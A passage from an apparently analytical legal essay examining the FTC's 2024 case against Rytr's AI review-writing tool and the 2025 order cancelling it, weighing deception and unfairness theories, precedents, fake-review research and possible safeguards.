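If the tool really had no legitimate use, Ferguson wrote, "I might agree with the Commission's decision to file this complaint". He also accepted that courts had long allowed the FTC to ban products whose only reasonable use was to help someone break Section 5. His disagreement with the majority over Rytr was therefore largely about whether the tool had a legitimate use. He called the majority's claim that it had none mere assertion and "entirely implausible", since a tool good only for fake reviews ought to have produced at least one that the FTC could point to.

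Ferguson overstated the weakness of the majority's case. He said that the complaint contained "no factual allegations lending plausibility" to its conclusion, but his dissent does not discuss the usage records. Holyoak's dissent does, and she acknowledged in a footnote that the FTC's examples of high-volume use "seem likely to have been fake if used". Ferguson joined her dissent, so both commissioners who opposed the case had signed a statement containing that concession.

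The majority overstated its case too. Its usage figures suggest that some subscribers produced fake reviews but do not show how the others used the tool. Holyoak noted that even the 630 people who had generated more than 100 reviews might have done so over months or years. She and Ferguson also described a plausible honest use, in which a subscriber edits a generated draft.

Whether legitimate use of Rytr's tool was "de minimis" may depend on whether one counts customers or reviews. The FTC had little basis for claiming that only a negligible share of customers used the tool honestly. But a small number of dishonest heavy users could have generated far more reviews than everyone else, so the term might be accurate if it refers to reviews. The FTC did not specify in its complaint which measure it meant. A trial could have produced the evidence, for example through testimony from Rytr's customers.

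### Copyright law, pencils and printers

Ferguson thought the tool had honest uses, so he turned to other areas of law that deal with such products. In *Sony v. Universal City Studios* (1984), film studios tried to hold Sony responsible when people copied television programmes with its Betamax video recorder. The Supreme Court ruled for Sony because the recorder was capable of "substantial noninfringing uses". Patent law similarly allows a company to sell a part that customers could use to infringe a patent, as long as the part has other uses.

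The *Sony* comparison helps Rytr but is not decisive. The courts in that case had trial evidence about how people used the recorder, and the Supreme Court found that the main use, recording a programme to watch later, was lawful. Nobody established anything similar about Rytr's review feature. Sony also had no further contact with a recorder after selling it, whereas Rytr ran its software for customers and kept records of what they generated.

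Ferguson's other copyright example was *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), in which film and music companies sued the makers of file-sharing software. The software had lawful uses, but the Supreme Court held that its makers could be liable because they had distributed it to promote infringement. Ferguson concluded that suppliers should be liable only if they are knowingly involved in someone else's wrongdoing.

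*Grokster* also shows that having an honest use does not always protect a product's supplier. The Court noted that the companies had courted former users of Napster, a service notorious for piracy, had not tried to filter out infringing files, and earned more from advertising as people used the software more. The FTC could have tried to build a similar case from Rytr's marketing and its lack of limits, but this would have been difficult. The Court said that a failure to filter would not be enough by itself, and Rytr charged a flat fee for all its writing tools, so it earned nothing extra when a customer on the unlimited plan generated 10,000 more reviews.

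These laws also differ from Section 5 in purpose. A copyright defendant may have to pay damages, and Ferguson's comparison with aiding and abetting a crime involves punishment. Kalodner wrote in *Regina* that the FTC Act exists to protect the public, "not to punish a wrongdoer", which is why intention did not matter there. That is a reason to require less of the FTC than of a prosecutor, but a limit is still needed because an order can take a useful product off the market.

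Ferguson's best-known objection is that the majority's theory would condemn the makers of pencils, paper, printers, smartphones, word processors and billboards, since people can use all of them to deceive. Ferguson and Meador repeated much of the list in the set-aside order. Ferguson also argued on free-speech grounds that if the FTC could ban a writing tool because some users might lie, it could ban Microsoft Word.

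This objection would defeat a claim that possible misuse was enough, but the majority alleged that Rytr's tool had almost no other use, which nobody could say about a pencil. A dedicated review generator is also much narrower than a word processor, and Rytr's made up the story that someone writing a fake review in Word would have to invent. The FTC also had records of what customers had done with the tool, so it did not have to rely on what they might do.

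None of this proves that the tool was unlawful. Reviews are legal, so specialising in them does not by itself make a product suspect. But the replies show that Ferguson's examples of pencils and printers rebut a broader theory than the one in the complaint. His stronger argument is that the FTC had not proved the narrower theory it alleged.

### Three test cases

A word processor is the easiest case. Its maker writes none of the customer's claims, designs the product for every kind of document, and usually doesn't know what any one customer is writing. The maker would not be liable under the 2025 set-aside order, or under the 2024 majority's theory, because the product has obvious legitimate uses. It could be liable if it hosted the documents, learned that a customer was using them for fraud, and kept serving that customer.

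At the other extreme, the supplier of a punchboard designed for selling goods is liable without proof that it knew what any particular shop would do. This is fairly consistent with a knowledge requirement, because if a product's only realistic use is unlawful, anyone who sells it has reason to know what the buyer will do. The FTC does not need complaints or customer records to prove that the seller had reason to know.

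The difficult case is a review tool that has honest uses, but whose provider can see from its logs that one customer is mass-producing reviews of counterfeit goods. Rytr's situation was close to this, as one subscriber generated tens of thousands of reviews of "replica" handbags and watches. The complaint quotes a review of a "Gucci GG Canvas Messenger Bag Replica" that praises the bag's "hard shell exterior", which a canvas bag is unlikely to have. Because the review calls the bag a replica, shoppers would not think they were buying a real Gucci. The review would instead deceive them by suggesting that the reviewer had used the bag and liked it.

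For that customer, such logs would probably give the company reason to know, because no one can have personal experience of tens of thousands of handbags and watches. The customer might have been testing the software or collecting sample text, but a reasonable firm would at least ask. The goods are another warning sign, since sellers often use "replica" to mean counterfeit.

The first of two complications is whether a company "has" facts that sit unread in its database. Waltham's officers had received the complaints against Singer, while the FTC did not allege that any Rytr employee had looked at the usage data. If unread logs count, an AI company that keeps records of its customers' requests may have to monitor those records, but if they don't, a company can protect itself by not looking. The set-aside order does not settle this, because the FTC faulted the complaint for not connecting the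 logs to Rytr's knowledge but did not say that logs could never establish knowledge.

The other is publication. Ferguson and Meador stressed that the FTC had not alleged that Rytr knew the reviews "were ever in fact published". If they meant that the FTC must find a posted review, an online search might have been enough. If they meant that Rytr must have known of a specific posted review, very few toolmakers would be liable, because they rarely track what customers do with the tool's output. The second reading would also leave little of the "reason to know" standard that the order had just endorsed.

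Even a favourable answer on both points would not have justified the 2024 order. Logs about one customer give a company reason to know only about that customer. Rytr sold subscriptions, so it could have closed that customer's account, much as Waltham could have cancelled Singer's licence. An order requiring Rytr to act on warning signs in its logs would have fitted the evidence better than a ban on selling the feature to anyone. To justify a total ban, the FTC still needed to show that the tool had almost no honest use.

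The Shell statement may provide a way around the knowledge problem. Pitofsky and colleagues wrote that a supplier is liable if it has "knowledge or reason to expect that consumers may possibly be deceived". This is a much lower standard than reason to know that a customer will break the law. Rytr could surely have expected that some of its reviews might deceive someone. But a pencil maker could expect the same of some of what its customers write, so the wording cannot sensibly apply to every tool. Ferguson quoted it in support of a knowledge requirement, but that requirement would have very little force if the wording did apply to every tool.

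The sentence covers only "the originator" of a false or misleading representation who "passes on" that representation. Shell had made the 32-foot claim before its customers repeated it. The maker of a word processor has made no claim for anyone to repeat, so the looser wording does not cover it.

Generative AI is harder to classify because the software composes the claim. The FTC could argue that Rytr was the originator of the sentence about the shinier coat, since the customer typed nothing like it. Rytr could reply that the software wrote the sentence at a customer's request, that no employee had seen it, and that it became a claim about a real dog only when the customer adopted it. Rytr's reply seems closer to the existing cases, in which the supplier knew what its labels, price lists or test results contained. But those cases all involved material a person had written in advance, and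 the *Shell* standard comes from a settlement that no court reviewed. In the set-aside order, the FTC did not consider whether a company can be the originator of what its model writes.

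## When a tool's likely misuse counts as an unfair practice

The FTC's second charge against Rytr was unfairness, which did not depend on who had deceived whom. In *FTC v. Neovi, Inc.*, Judge McKeown (2010) wrote that the FTC can establish unfairness without proving that the company actually knew about the harm.

Congress limited the unfairness charge in 1994 by adding Section 5(n) to the FTC Act (15 U.S.C. § 45(n)). It did so after growing criticism of how freely the FTC used its unfairness power, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* in a 2023 case about location data. The FTC must establish three elements, the first of which is that the practice "causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers".

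*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024) disputed two of them, and Ferguson and Meador rejected the same two when they cancelled the order.

| Element | FTC complaint, 2024 | Holyoak, 2024 | FTC set-aside order, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial injury, caused or likely | Fake reviews would lead shoppers to waste money and cost honest sellers business | Nobody had alleged a posted review, so the harm was speculative | The alleged facts showed neither injury nor a likelihood of it |
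| Not reasonably avoidable | Shoppers could not tell the reviews from real ones | No answer | No finding |
| Not outweighed by benefits | The tool had no legitimate benefits | It saved honest reviewers time and gave them ideas | The FTC had no evidence for its claim, and its own description of the tool contradicted it |

### "Likely to cause" and the missing review

"Unfairness requires proof—not speculation—of harm," Holyoak wrote, citing the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness, which excluded "merely speculative harms". Taken literally, her sentence would require too much, because the words "likely to cause" allow the FTC to act before anyone is hurt. It would also require proof too early, since a federal court will let a case proceed if the facts alleged in the complaint "raise a reasonable expectation that discovery will reveal evidence".

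She argued that if injury was likely, the FTC should have been able to find at least one false review written with Rytr that someone had posted. This argument has some force because Rytr had launched the feature more than three years before the FTC brought its case.

A Rytr draft can harm a shopper only if a customer posts it with something false still in it, the review site leaves it up, and the shopper relies on it and makes a worse purchase. The FTC had no direct evidence of any of these steps.

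However, the test is whether the practice as a whole is likely to cause injury, and a practice can meet it even if most individual drafts are harmless. Suppose that each of the 114 subscribers who generated over 1,000 reviews had only a 5% chance of posting false ones, and decided independently. The chance that at least one of them posted false reviews would still be 1 − 0.95<sup>114</sup>, or more than 99%, so some injury was very likely. It is harder to say whether the injury would be substantial without knowing how many reviews reached shoppers.

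The FTC's Idaho case against Kochava is a good test of Holyoak's demand. Kochava sold location data from mobile phones, and the FTC sued because buyers could use the data to trace people to places such as abortion clinics. Judge Winmill dismissed the first complaint in May 2023 because the FTC had said only that buyers "could" harm people and had not "attached any degree of probability" to the risk.

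The FTC tried again with examples of people harmed when their location and app data was disclosed. Kochava objected that none of the examples involved its own data. In his second *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2024), Winmill replied that this "misses the point", because harm from similar data made harm from Kochava's data more likely. He again refused to dismiss the case in February 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kochava Can’t Escape FTC’s Unfair Location Data Selling Claims* (2025).

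By that reasoning, the FTC did not need to show that anyone had posted a review written with Rytr. It could have cited fake reviews written with similar tools, but it cited none. Its complaint was still stronger than the first one against Kochava, because the usage records gave a judge some basis for estimating the risk. The Rytr complaint would probably have survived a motion to dismiss on this element in Winmill's court. Other judges may not follow him, and a law-journal article, *Misinterpreting Section 5(n) of the FTC Act*, criticises his first two rulings.

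The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, took a stricter view in *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2016). A medical laboratory had exposed a file with the personal details of roughly 9,300 patients on a file-sharing network, but nobody could show that any patient had suffered identity theft or other tangible harm. The FTC argued that a practice could be "likely" to cause injury even if the chance was low, as long as the injury would be large. The judges disagreed, though they accepted that the FTC could reasonably interpret "likely" as not requiring a high probability. They suspended the FTC's order while the laboratory appealed.

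The judges also gave weight to the years that had passed without any sign that someone had misused the file, which supports Holyoak's inference from the missing review. But harm from fake reviews is harder to see than identity theft. A shopper who buys a bad shampoo because of a fake review may blame the shampoo. According to McGinn, Leonhardt and Dhaliwal (2018), the court's final decision that year struck down the FTC's order as too vague and left a critical question about the scope of unfairness unresolved.

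*Neovi* is the closest precedent for a toolmaker. Its website, Qchex, let users create cheques by typing in bank details, without properly checking that the account was theirs. Over six years, Qchex froze more than 13,750 accounts for fraud. Those accounts had produced nearly 155,000 cheques worth over $402 million, more than half the total value drawn through the site. The company argued that its users had created the cheques. Judge McKeown replied that by this logic a publisher does not create books. The judge held that a company can be liable for facilitating someone else's scheme if the injury was "a predictable consequence".

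The court accepted figures from Qchex's own database as evidence of injury, although the exact number of fraudulent cheques was unknown. That helps the case against Rytr, which also relied on company records. But Qchex had received thousands of complaints, had itself identified the suspect accounts, and delivered the cheques as well as creating them. Nobody alleged that anyone had complained about Rytr's reviews. Neither Holyoak nor the set-aside order discussed *Neovi*, although Consumer Reports had relied on the case in its comment on the settlement.

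Ferguson and Meador gave no reasons for their finding on injury. They discussed the usage records only under the deception charge. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*, interpreted the reversal to mean that the FTC will require evidence of consumer harm before it alleges unfairness. The reversal order was slightly less strict, because under it facts showing a likelihood of injury would still be enough.

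### Whether the FTC could have traced the reviews

Rytr's records gave the FTC good leads, including the names of garage door and moving companies. If searching online for the generated text had failed, investigators could have used civil investigative demands to get reviews, including deleted ones, from the review sites and compared their posting dates and account details with Rytr's records. A single match for the business whose name matched a customer's email address would have answered Holyoak directly.

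Researchers have done comparable work without the power to compel anyone. *Misinformation and Mistrust* (Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li, 2024), a draft of the study discussed below, followed about 1,500 Amazon products whose sellers had sought fake reviews in private Facebook groups.

Tracing would not have found every review. Customers may have edited the text enough to defeat a search, and some inputs, such as "this garage door specialist", named no business. The sellers of replica goods may have posted reviews on their own websites, which could have disappeared by 2024. The counts may also be inflated. Rytr offered up to three versions per request, so if its records listed each version separately, the 39,200 reviews of replica goods could represent about 13,100 requests, which is still more than 420 a day.

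Even without finding a posted review, the FTC could have tested the claim that the tool had almost no honest use in at least two ways. It could have entered detailed, truthful accounts of real purchases and counted the false claims the software added. It could also have asked a random sample of customers, including light users, what they did with the drafts.

### What fake reviews cost shoppers

Economists have measured how much shoppers lose once fake reviews are posted. In *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare*, Akesson, Hahn and colleagues (2022) asked 10,000 people in the UK to choose one of five products, including one inferior and one superior product, on a website resembling Amazon. Fake reviews made people more likely to choose poor products, and Akesson and colleagues estimated in the paper's 2023 version that shoppers lost about $0.12 for each dollar spent.

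That is the direct effect in an artificial shop. In a real market, sellers also adjust their prices. *Misinformation and Mistrust* (Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li, 2025) models this for Amazon and finds that fake reviews leave consumers worse off and shift sales from honest to dishonest sellers. Most of the loss comes from people buying worse products. General mistrust of ratings does less damage, because sellers who cannot rely on a good rating have to compete harder on price.

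Only the earlier draft gives figures here, and it put the net loss at about $0.24, or 1% of the median purchase price. The typical seller who bought fake reviews could charge $0.23 more, while the typical honest seller charged $0.06 less. The draft also found that Amazon would lose slightly by eliminating fake reviews, but the 2025 version concludes that fake reviews ultimately harm the platform, so the other figures may have changed too.

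A loss of 1% can still legally count as substantial. McKeown noted that a practice may cause substantial injury by doing "small harm to a large number of people". Honest sellers' lost sales are less directly relevant, because Section 5(n) is about injury to consumers. The FTC therefore alleged that such losses could reduce choice and quality for shoppers.

The evidence on AI-written reviews is newer and much less direct. In *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026) analysed 13.8 million reviews posted on Trustpilot in 2023 and 2024. Because they could not tell which reviews AI had written, they looked at the week before and the week after OpenAI released a new model or cut its prices, and compared reviews linked to a confirmed transaction with unverified ones, which are easier to fake.

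After these events, the average unverified rating fell by 0.017 stars relative to verified ratings. The share of one-star reviews rose by 0.34 percentage points and the share of five-star reviews fell by 0.46. New models drove the change, rather than lower prices. Lerman and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that businesses were using AI to attack competitors, although Trustpilot may have been better at removing fake praise.

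A more innocent possibility is that better models helped truly unhappy customers write reviews they would not otherwise have posted, which is very close to the benefit Holyoak saw in Rytr. The study cannot distinguish between the two explanations or measure how common AI-written reviews are. Estimates for fake reviews in general vary widely. Consumer Reports cited studies that put them at around 30% and 39% of online reviews, while Trustpilot reports removing about 6% of its reviews as fake.

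None of this research measured Rytr's effect, but it supports the assumption that fake reviews hurt shoppers once posted. The FTC's case was therefore weakest on the question of how many of Rytr's drafts were posted online.

### Whether shoppers could protect themselves

The FTC's strongest claim was that consumers could not reasonably avoid the injury, and nobody in the case contested it. Courts ask whether consumers had a free and informed choice, and a shopper who believes a fake review does not have one. Consumers' ability to get their money back later may not help the company either. In *Neovi*, the court counted the time and trouble it took victims to recover their money from banks as part of the injury.

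The research supports the FTC here. In a draft, Gandhi and colleagues found that Amazon shoppers had a reasonable idea of how common fake reviews were but did poorly at identifying which products had them. Lerman and colleagues cite several studies in which both people and advanced language models struggled to detect AI-written reviews. Relying on confirmed purchases only partly helps, because some sellers secretly refund reviewers who buy the product.

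Shoppers can only partly protect themselves. An educational intervention in the experiment by Akesson and colleagues reduced the harm from fake reviews by 44%. Shoppers may also never see the suspect reviews if they read only a summary. An undated working paper, *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews*, found that products more likely to have fake reviews rose by around 20% in sales rank after Amazon introduced AI-written review summaries.

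### The dog shampoo and the benefits of a wrong draft

Holyoak's most original argument was that a draft's errors can make it useful. She used the FTC's example of a dog shampoo review, in which Rytr's software had invented a claim that the dog was shedding less. A real customer who hadn't thought to mention shedding might read that draft and remember that their dog has been shedding more since they started using the shampoo. If they correct the sentence and post the review, other shoppers learn about a real fault.

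This could certainly happen, but only if the reviewer has used the product, checks the draft and corrects it. If the reviewer doesn't correct it, or has never owned a dog, shoppers will read the opposite of the truth. The question "Did you notice any change in shedding?" would also have prompted the memory, without supplying a false answer. The example is therefore a good argument for software that helps people write reviews, but a weaker one for software that makes up their experiences.

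Holyoak also pointed out that quick drafting saves time and may lead more honest customers to post reviews, which would help other shoppers and good businesses. These benefits are more ordinary and probably more important. She added that customers may value an unlimited plan covering more than 40 kinds of writing. That is true, but Rytr could have limited reviews without limiting emails or blog posts.

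The FTC had alleged that a service generating unlimited false reviews had "no legitimate benefits to the public." That is hard to dispute only because it assumes the reviews are false. Ferguson and Meador fairly objected that the FTC had offered no "empirical or even qualitative evidence" for its claim that the tool had little or no legitimate use.

Ferguson and Meador's reasoning was also incomplete. They wrote that "almost all tools have both legal and illegal uses", and that consumers benefit from new tools. Under the deception charge, a real legitimate use would have defeated the claim that Rytr's tool was inherently deceptive. Section 5(n) instead requires weighing the harm to consumers against the benefits. A tool with some honest users can still be unfair if the harm from its other users outweighs the benefits, and Ferguson and Meador estimated neither.

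*Neovi* shows how a court might make the comparison. A law professor who specialised in payment systems testified for the FTC that large banks offered the same service more cheaply and securely, and that companies such as PayPal offered similar ones, so consumers gained little from Qchex. The company answered only with a short declaration from one of its executives, which the trial judge dismissed as self-serving.

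By the same argument, the benefits of Rytr's feature would have counted for less, since an honest reviewer could get a draft from ChatGPT. A fake reviewer could too, but that might not have helped Rytr in court. McKeown held that it is "no defense" for a company that causes injury to say that someone else would have caused it anyway. Counting substitutes against a product's benefits but not its harms favours the FTC. It makes less sense as a guide to policy, because if fake reviewers can easily switch tools, banning one tool protects few shoppers.

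### A ban or safeguards

Holyoak thought that even if the FTC had adequately alleged a violation, it went "too far" by banning Rytr from offering any review service. In her view, the FTC had alleged that some customers might misuse a neutral tool, and it should not ban useful products for that reason. That description is debatable because the software invented so much of each review, but her objection to the ban does not depend on the tool being neutral, since the ban had no exception for a safer one.

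The FTC had obtained a more precise remedy in *Neovi*. The court prohibited Qchex from creating or delivering cheques unless it first carried out specified verification procedures, so the company could stay in business if it fixed the problem. An order against Rytr could have allowed review tools that met certain conditions:

- **A volume cap.** Few honest customers need more than ten reviews a month. With that limit, the customer who generated 39,200 reviews of replica goods in a month would have needed 3,920 accounts. But a cap would do little about a business owner who wants five fake reviews, and people can open several accounts.
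- **Required facts.** Rytr could have asked customers when they bought the product and what happened, and restricted the software to rewording their answers. This would stop the software from inventing a shinier coat. It would not stop a customer from lying on the form, although they would have to make up each story themselves.
- **Proof of purchase.** A receipt would exclude many people who had never used the product. It would also burden honest reviewers, and Rytr, which did not sell the products, would have had trouble checking it. Sellers could still pay people to buy and praise their goods.
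- **Monitoring.** Closing accounts with unexplained high volumes would target the worst users, but only after they had generated many reviews.

Combining the first two would probably have removed most of the harm the FTC described while keeping most of the benefits Holyoak described. The details would matter, as Qchex's experience shows. In 2005 it began sending small deposits to users' bank accounts and asking them to report the amount, but it checked only one account per user and exempted emailed cheques, so fraudsters could easily avoid verification.

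A narrower order would also have been hard to word. If it had told Rytr to take "reasonable" precautions, a court might have thrown it out as too vague, as happened with the order against LabMD. A fixed cap would have been easier to enforce but also easier to work around. The total ban avoided both problems, and Rytr had accepted it. Ferguson and Meador did not consider a narrower order because they found no violation to remedy.

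## How and why the FTC cancelled its own final order

The order against Rytr was final and had 19 years left to run, and Rytr had given up its right to challenge it in court. Ferguson and Meador had criticized the complaint, but they needed separate legal authority to cancel the order.

### The power to reopen an order

Section 5(b) of the FTC Act lets the FTC alter or cancel its own orders if changes in the facts or the law require it, or if the public interest requires it. Ferguson and Meador relied only on the public interest ground.

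The public interest is a broad ground for reopening an order. In the set-aside order, the FTC quoted the Supreme Court's remark in *FTC v. Klesner* (1929) that the agency "exercises a broad discretion" in deciding what the public interest is. It also cited a 1967 appeals court ruling that reopening a case requires no "higher standard of public interest" than starting one. But this discretion has limits. The FTC lost *Klesner* because the Court considered the dispute a private quarrel between two sellers of window shades.

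A company can petition for release from an order under the FTC's Rule 2.51. It must swear to specific facts, and the FTC takes public comments for 30 days. The company then has to show why the order should change. *Order Granting Petition to Reopen and Set Aside*, the FTC's 2025 decision about Chevron, describes this burden as "not a light one".

The FTC can also act on its own initiative under Rule 3.72(b). It must serve the company with an order to show cause, which states the proposed changes and the reasons for them. The company then has 30 days to answer. If it does not object, or raises no factual dispute, the commissioners can decide without a hearing.

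The FTC cancelled the Rytr order on its own initiative and skipped most of the procedure. Rytr had agreed to the cancellation and waived its rights under Rule 3.72(b), so the FTC issued no order to show cause and did not wait 30 days. Ferguson and Meador approved the cancellation 2-0 on 22 December 2025, and Bloomberg Government's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) appeared that afternoon. One online aggregator mistakenly dates the cancellation to April 2026.

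The show-cause procedure protects a company that opposes a change to its order. No one else has a right to object, so when the company would benefit from the change and waives that right, nobody has to argue for keeping the order. The FTC took public comments before it made the Rytr settlement final, but the set-aside order doesn't mention any on the cancellation.

### The argument for cancelling

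The FTC's reasoning has five steps:

1. The facts in the complaint do not amount to a violation of Section 5.
2. An order that corrects no violation does not benefit consumers or the public.
3. The FTC must weigh the need to change an order against the need to keep it, a test it took from a 1987 decision about the supermarket chain Albertson's. If an order has no benefit, there is no need to keep it.
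4. The order burdens AI innovation, and because it has no benefit, the burden is undue.
5. The public interest therefore requires the FTC to cancel it.

The FTC's reasoning for cancelling the order depends almost entirely on its first step, which is open to dispute. Even if the deception charge was weak, the unfairness charge might well have survived a motion to dismiss, and one valid charge would have been enough to support some kind of order.

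An inadequate complaint would not prove that Rytr acted lawfully. The FTC first wrote that "the specific facts set forth in the Complaint" did not support a violation, but in the next sentence it treated as established that Rytr's services "did not violate Section 5". The staff's file may have been no stronger than the complaint, since Ferguson had written in 2024 that he had seen no evidence that the tool lacked honest uses. But the set-aside order does not mention any new investigation.

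In the second step, the FTC also treats a lack of legal authority as a lack of benefit. A ban on review generators could protect some shoppers from fake reviews even if the FTC had no legal basis for imposing it. A better argument is that the FTC should not restrict a company without showing that it broke the law, however useful the restriction may be. If the complaint alleged no violation, that would be reason enough to cancel the order, whether or not the company sold an AI product.

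### How little "undue burden" contributes

The phrase "unduly burdens" came from the AI Action Plan and featured prominently in the FTC's announcement. It adds little to the FTC's argument, because the agency did not identify any lost sales, compliance costs or abandoned products. Rytr had already dropped its review feature, and the FTC did not say that the company wanted to restore it.

The case may have burdened other companies more than Rytr. Holyoak had warned in her dissent that companies "track such settlements" and may change their behaviour for fear of being next. Her concern was reasonable because the FTC had left the limits of its theory unclear. Ferguson and Meador quoted a similar warning from Ferguson's dissent that the case risked "strangling a potentially revolutionary technology in its cradle". But they did not name a company that had held back a product because of the case.

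The best evidence that the phrase was unnecessary is an FTC decision unrelated to AI. In July 2025 the FTC cancelled a settlement over Exxon Mobil's purchase of Pioneer, another oil producer. The settlement had kept Pioneer's founder, Scott Sheffield, off Exxon's board because the FTC alleged that he had tried to coordinate oil output with rival producers. The commissioners reasoned that the complaint had pleaded no violation, so the order benefited nobody and the public interest required them to cancel it. Exxon, like Rytr, consented and waived its rights under Rule 3.72(b).

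The commissioners used similar wording in both cases, describing the Exxon order as "untethered from any cognizable legal theory" and Rytr's as "untethered from an actual legal violation". They also wrote of each order that they could not "conceive of any need to continue" it. The argument in the Rytr decision would reach the same conclusion without its references to AI.

The phrase would matter more if a complaint were sound but the resulting order were expensive for an AI company to follow. The FTC would then have to decide how much burden was too much. Its reasoning about Rytr doesn't show how it would decide, because the agency called the burden undue only after finding that the order had no legal basis.

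### Whether the FTC acted too early

In his 2024 dissent, Ferguson argued that Rytr had not broken the law. He also gave two reasons why the case was against the public interest. One was that the FTC's "aggressive move into AI regulation is premature". He wrote that neither AI's critics nor its enthusiasts really understood its potential, and that this ignorance was a reason "to stay our hand". He attributed much of America's commercial success to its tolerance of new industries. He also wrote that Congress had not given the FTC the power to regulate AI.

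This is a good argument against broad rules for a technology that regulators do not understand, but it fits the Rytr case poorly. The FTC had objected to one feature of one product, and the ban did not mention AI. The FTC did not need to know whether AI will one day match human intelligence, a question Ferguson raised, to judge a tool that makes up a dog owner's experience with a shampoo.

Ferguson also wrote that the law should punish people who cheat with AI "no differently than if they use quill and parchment". By that principle, a technology's novelty should neither count against a company nor excuse it. He could reply that he meant people who misuse tools, and that his caution was for the toolmakers. An early mistake about toolmakers' liability could affect other developers, who might drop useful features to be safe. But that is a reason to get the law right in the first case, not necessarily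 a reason to wait.

Ferguson did not say how long the FTC should wait. When it cancelled the order 15 months later, it still called the AI industry "nascent".

### The free-speech argument

Ferguson's other reason was that the First Amendment limits the government's power over the "inputs of speech". He cited Supreme Court decisions that struck down limits on political spending, a tax on paper and ink, and a tax on advertising in larger newspapers. A government that controls what people need to speak can silence them without banning any particular opinion. Software that drafts text could plausibly count as one of those inputs.

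The precedents differ from the Rytr case because they involved newspapers and political campaigns. The First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial advertising, and a fake review that a business posts about itself is similar to such advertising. Rytr had also agreed to the ban.

Its customers had not, however, and an honest customer's review is protected speech. The free-speech argument therefore has some force against a total ban, which also took the tool away from honest reviewers, but it would be much weaker against a cap on volume. The ban restricted reviewers little in practice, because they could still write reviews themselves or use a general chatbot. Ferguson and Meador left the free-speech argument out of the set-aside order.

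### What had changed since 2024

An obvious objection to the reversal is that the FTC's membership and the president's AI policy changed between December 2024 and December 2025, but Rytr's conduct and Section 5 did not. If such changes are enough to justify cancelling a final order, a company's obligations under one can depend on who won the last election.

Section 5(b) allows the FTC to set aside a final order if facts or law have changed or if the public interest requires it, so the FTC did not need to show a change in facts or law. The reversal also shows how few limits the public-interest ground has, especially when the company agrees.

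Ferguson and Meador were much stricter with Scott Zuckerman, whose petition they refused around the same time. Zuckerman had run SpyFone, which sold apps for secretly monitoring other people's phones. A 2021 order banned him from the surveillance business and required security checks at his other companies. According to the FTC, he argued that the order burdened his new businesses and that the agency's regulatory priorities had changed. The commissioners found no relevant change in fact or law and called his claim about the burden "conclusory". About 21 of the 27 public comments opposed him, and the commissioners quoted several of them in their decision.

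The FTC had good reasons to treat Zuckerman differently. It still stood by its complaint in his case, which alleged that an intruder had obtained data about some 2,200 people, and it found that he had not fully complied with the order. But the set-aside order gives no more evidence of a burden on Rytr than Zuckerman's "conclusory" claim gave of a burden on him. If Rytr had filed a petition, it would have had to provide such evidence. The comparison suggests that the commissioners' opinion of the original complaint mattered far more than any burden.

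### Settlements as a source of law

Ferguson and Meador asked whether the complaint contained enough facts, as a judge would on a motion to dismiss. A company that settles never files that motion, so the FTC has less reason to include all its evidence in the complaint. The threshold for issuing a complaint is also low. If the FTC can cancel a settlement because the complaint contained too few facts, it could cancel many others.

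Holyoak's dissent contains the best reply. She thought the FTC should "steer clear of using settlements to advance claims" that a court would probably reject. She quoted a 2008 warning from William Kovacic, then a commissioner, that officials who expect a settlement can "relax the analytical standards" they would apply to a case headed for trial. Other companies then treat the untested theory as a guide to the law. On this view, a complaint that leads to a settlement needs more care, because no judge will check it.

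Rytr paid nothing under the consent order and gave up only a feature it had already dropped, so it had little reason to pay lawyers to fight. Its consent is therefore weak evidence that the FTC's theory was right.

The same criticism applies to the reversal, where Ferguson and Meador set out a narrower theory of liability with nobody opposing them. Lawyers are already advising companies to use that theory. The reversal order lists three situations in which a toolmaker may be liable, and Reed Smith says the list provides "a clear roadmap" for arguing against such claims. No court has tested either the original order or its reversal, and Rytr had no reason to appeal a decision in its favour.

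### The cost to finality

If the FTC can cancel settlements after an election, companies and the public may find it harder to rely on them. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, raised this concern when the oil companies Chevron and Hess petitioned the FTC to cancel a settlement over their merger. The group called the reopening of a final settlement "a highly unusual practice that should be strongly disfavored". It also saw the request as part of a "broader campaign of corporate clemency" by the Trump administration.

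The FTC replied that finality is valuable because it makes the law predictable, and that keeping an order without a legal basis would make the law less predictable, leaving companies that do nothing harmful to fear similar orders. This answer is reasonable if a settlement rests on a theory that almost any court would reject. It is less convincing for the Rytr settlement, because informed lawyers disagreed about the theory behind it. Ferguson and Meador did not discuss finality when they cancelled the Rytr order.

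The reversal probably did little direct damage in Rytr's case, since the order was only a year old and had little practical effect. It could do more damage to future negotiations, because a company that expects a friendlier commission after the next election has less reason to take a settlement seriously.

The FTC can also use Rule 3.72(b) to make an order stricter, as it proposed to do with Facebook's in 2023. That takes much longer than releasing a company from an order, because the company can contest the change instead of simply agreeing to it.

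Release from an order does not guarantee a company protection from later enforcement. The law firm Parker Poe, quoted in CFO Dive, warns that later commissions "may bring actions based on conduct that occurred in prior years". A company that launched a review generator like Rytr's today would be relying on the views of two commissioners, with no court ruling to protect it.

### How rare such reversals are

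Parker Poe's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider* (2025) calls the decision "an unusual move". According to Hogan Lovells, the FTC had reopened a decision on its own initiative only a handful of times in 25 years, nearly always to modify the order rather than cancel it. But the FTC cancelled two orders this way, Exxon's and Rytr's, within about five months. It cancelled the Chevron order on the same day as Exxon's.

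| Order | Original approval | Who sought the change | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chevron and Hess | January 2025, by 3-2 | The companies | Cancelled |
| Exxon and Pioneer | January 2025, with Ferguson and Holyoak dissenting | The FTC, after it rejected Sheffield's petition because the order did not bind him | Cancelled |
| SpyFone | December 2021, by 4-0 | Zuckerman | Kept |
| Rytr | December 2024, by 3-2 | The FTC | Cancelled |

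Ferguson and Holyoak had dissented from all three of the cancelled orders, which the previous majority had made final in its last weeks. Reed Smith calls Rytr "an obvious choice" for this reason. In this small group, Ferguson's earlier vote is a better predictor of cancellation than any connection with AI.

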